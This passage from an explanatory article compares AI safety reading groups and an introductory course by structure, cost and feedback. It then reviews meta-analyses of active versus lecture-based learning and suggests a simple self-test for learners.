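This supplies nearly everything that Elverlin's group lacks, and readers can copy the recall exercise for free. But most of the material comes from one book by two authors with a very definite view. Lens Academy's founder, commenting on the account, agreed that the book isn't perfect but found it fairly compelling as an introduction, and planned to add other resources.

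The closest match to Elverlin's group is a weekly reading group on evaluations, the tests that measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, sponsors the group, but it runs independently. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Evals*, someone presents for up to 20 minutes and the group then talks for 40. Attendees can volunteer to present, and authors often present their own papers. For example, *BlueDot Evals Reading Group* lists a session on 27 October 2026 at which Jonathan Bostock was to present a paper that he and his colleagues had posted in September. In February 2026 the group spent a session on RE-Bench, one of the tests Elverlin considers useless for decisions.

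| | Elverlin's group | Evaluations group | Lens Academy's introductory course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of material | Group picks the next text at each meeting | A paper a week, on a published schedule | One book, in order |
| Preparation | Optional | Not stated | Weekly reading and written exercises |
| Feedback | Discussion | Discussion | AI tutor, marked tests, discussion |
| Cost | No fee mentioned | No fee mentioned | Not stated |
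| Admission | Open | Open, with registration | Not stated |
| Technical practice | None described | None described | None described |
| Recency | Mostly recent texts, some older | Often papers from the past few months | A 2025 book |

People more interested in policy could try BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club*, which also opens with a short summary for anyone who hasn't finished the reading. One session covered two sections of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. BlueDot also runs courses, and their current dates and terms are on its website.

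A complete beginner would probably do best to take the Lens Academy course first and then join Elverlin's group to read the critics. Someone who wants a technical job should lean towards the evaluations group, but also needs to spend time writing code, because none of these will teach them to run an experiment.

### Is there evidence that it works?

There doesn't seem to be any study of what people learned from Elverlin's group or did afterwards. The group's notices give no attendance figures, and YouTube's view counts would only show how many people started a video. The most detailed account by a participant is the recollection of Drexler's session, whose writer noticed that the main question had gone unanswered. That suggests at least one person was listening critically, but it isn't evidence about learning in general. The Lens Academy account is fuller and very warm, but its author already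 thought AI safety was important, and nobody measured the change in reading habits it reports.

Research on university teaching gives some indirect evidence. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Scott Freeman and colleagues pooled the results of 225 studies comparing lectures with active learning in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *The Metamorphosing Professor* reports that the average failure rate was 33.8% in lecture courses and 21.8% in active ones. Test scores were also 0.47 standard deviations higher with active learning. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class would score higher than about 68% of students in a lecture class. According to *Small changes, big gains*, the benefit held regardless of subject, class size, course level or instructor experience.

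Critics complained that Freeman and colleagues had counted too many different things as active learning. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* addresses this by pooling studies of a single method, in which small groups of students work through guided questions. The failure rates were almost the same as Freeman's, at 22.3% with the method and 35.65% without it, but the gain in scores was smaller than Freeman's, at 0.29 standard deviations. Researchers still don't know which kinds of activity help students most.

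The recordings of Elverlin's group are lectures, so only watching them resembles the teaching that produced worse results. The live discussion is closer to active learning, but only for people who take part, and it is much less structured than exercises designed by a teacher. The students in these studies also had exams to pass, whereas people in a reading group attend by choice and can leave at any time. The research is a decent reason to write before watching and to speak up in a session, but it doesn't show how much anyone would gain.

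A learner can use the plan to test roughly whether watching the recordings helps, since week 3 has no recording and week 4 should have one. A week after finishing each text, the learner can write out its argument from memory and check it against the original. Two texts prove very little, but if the week 4 version is no better than the week 3 version, the time spent watching might be better spent on a second critic.
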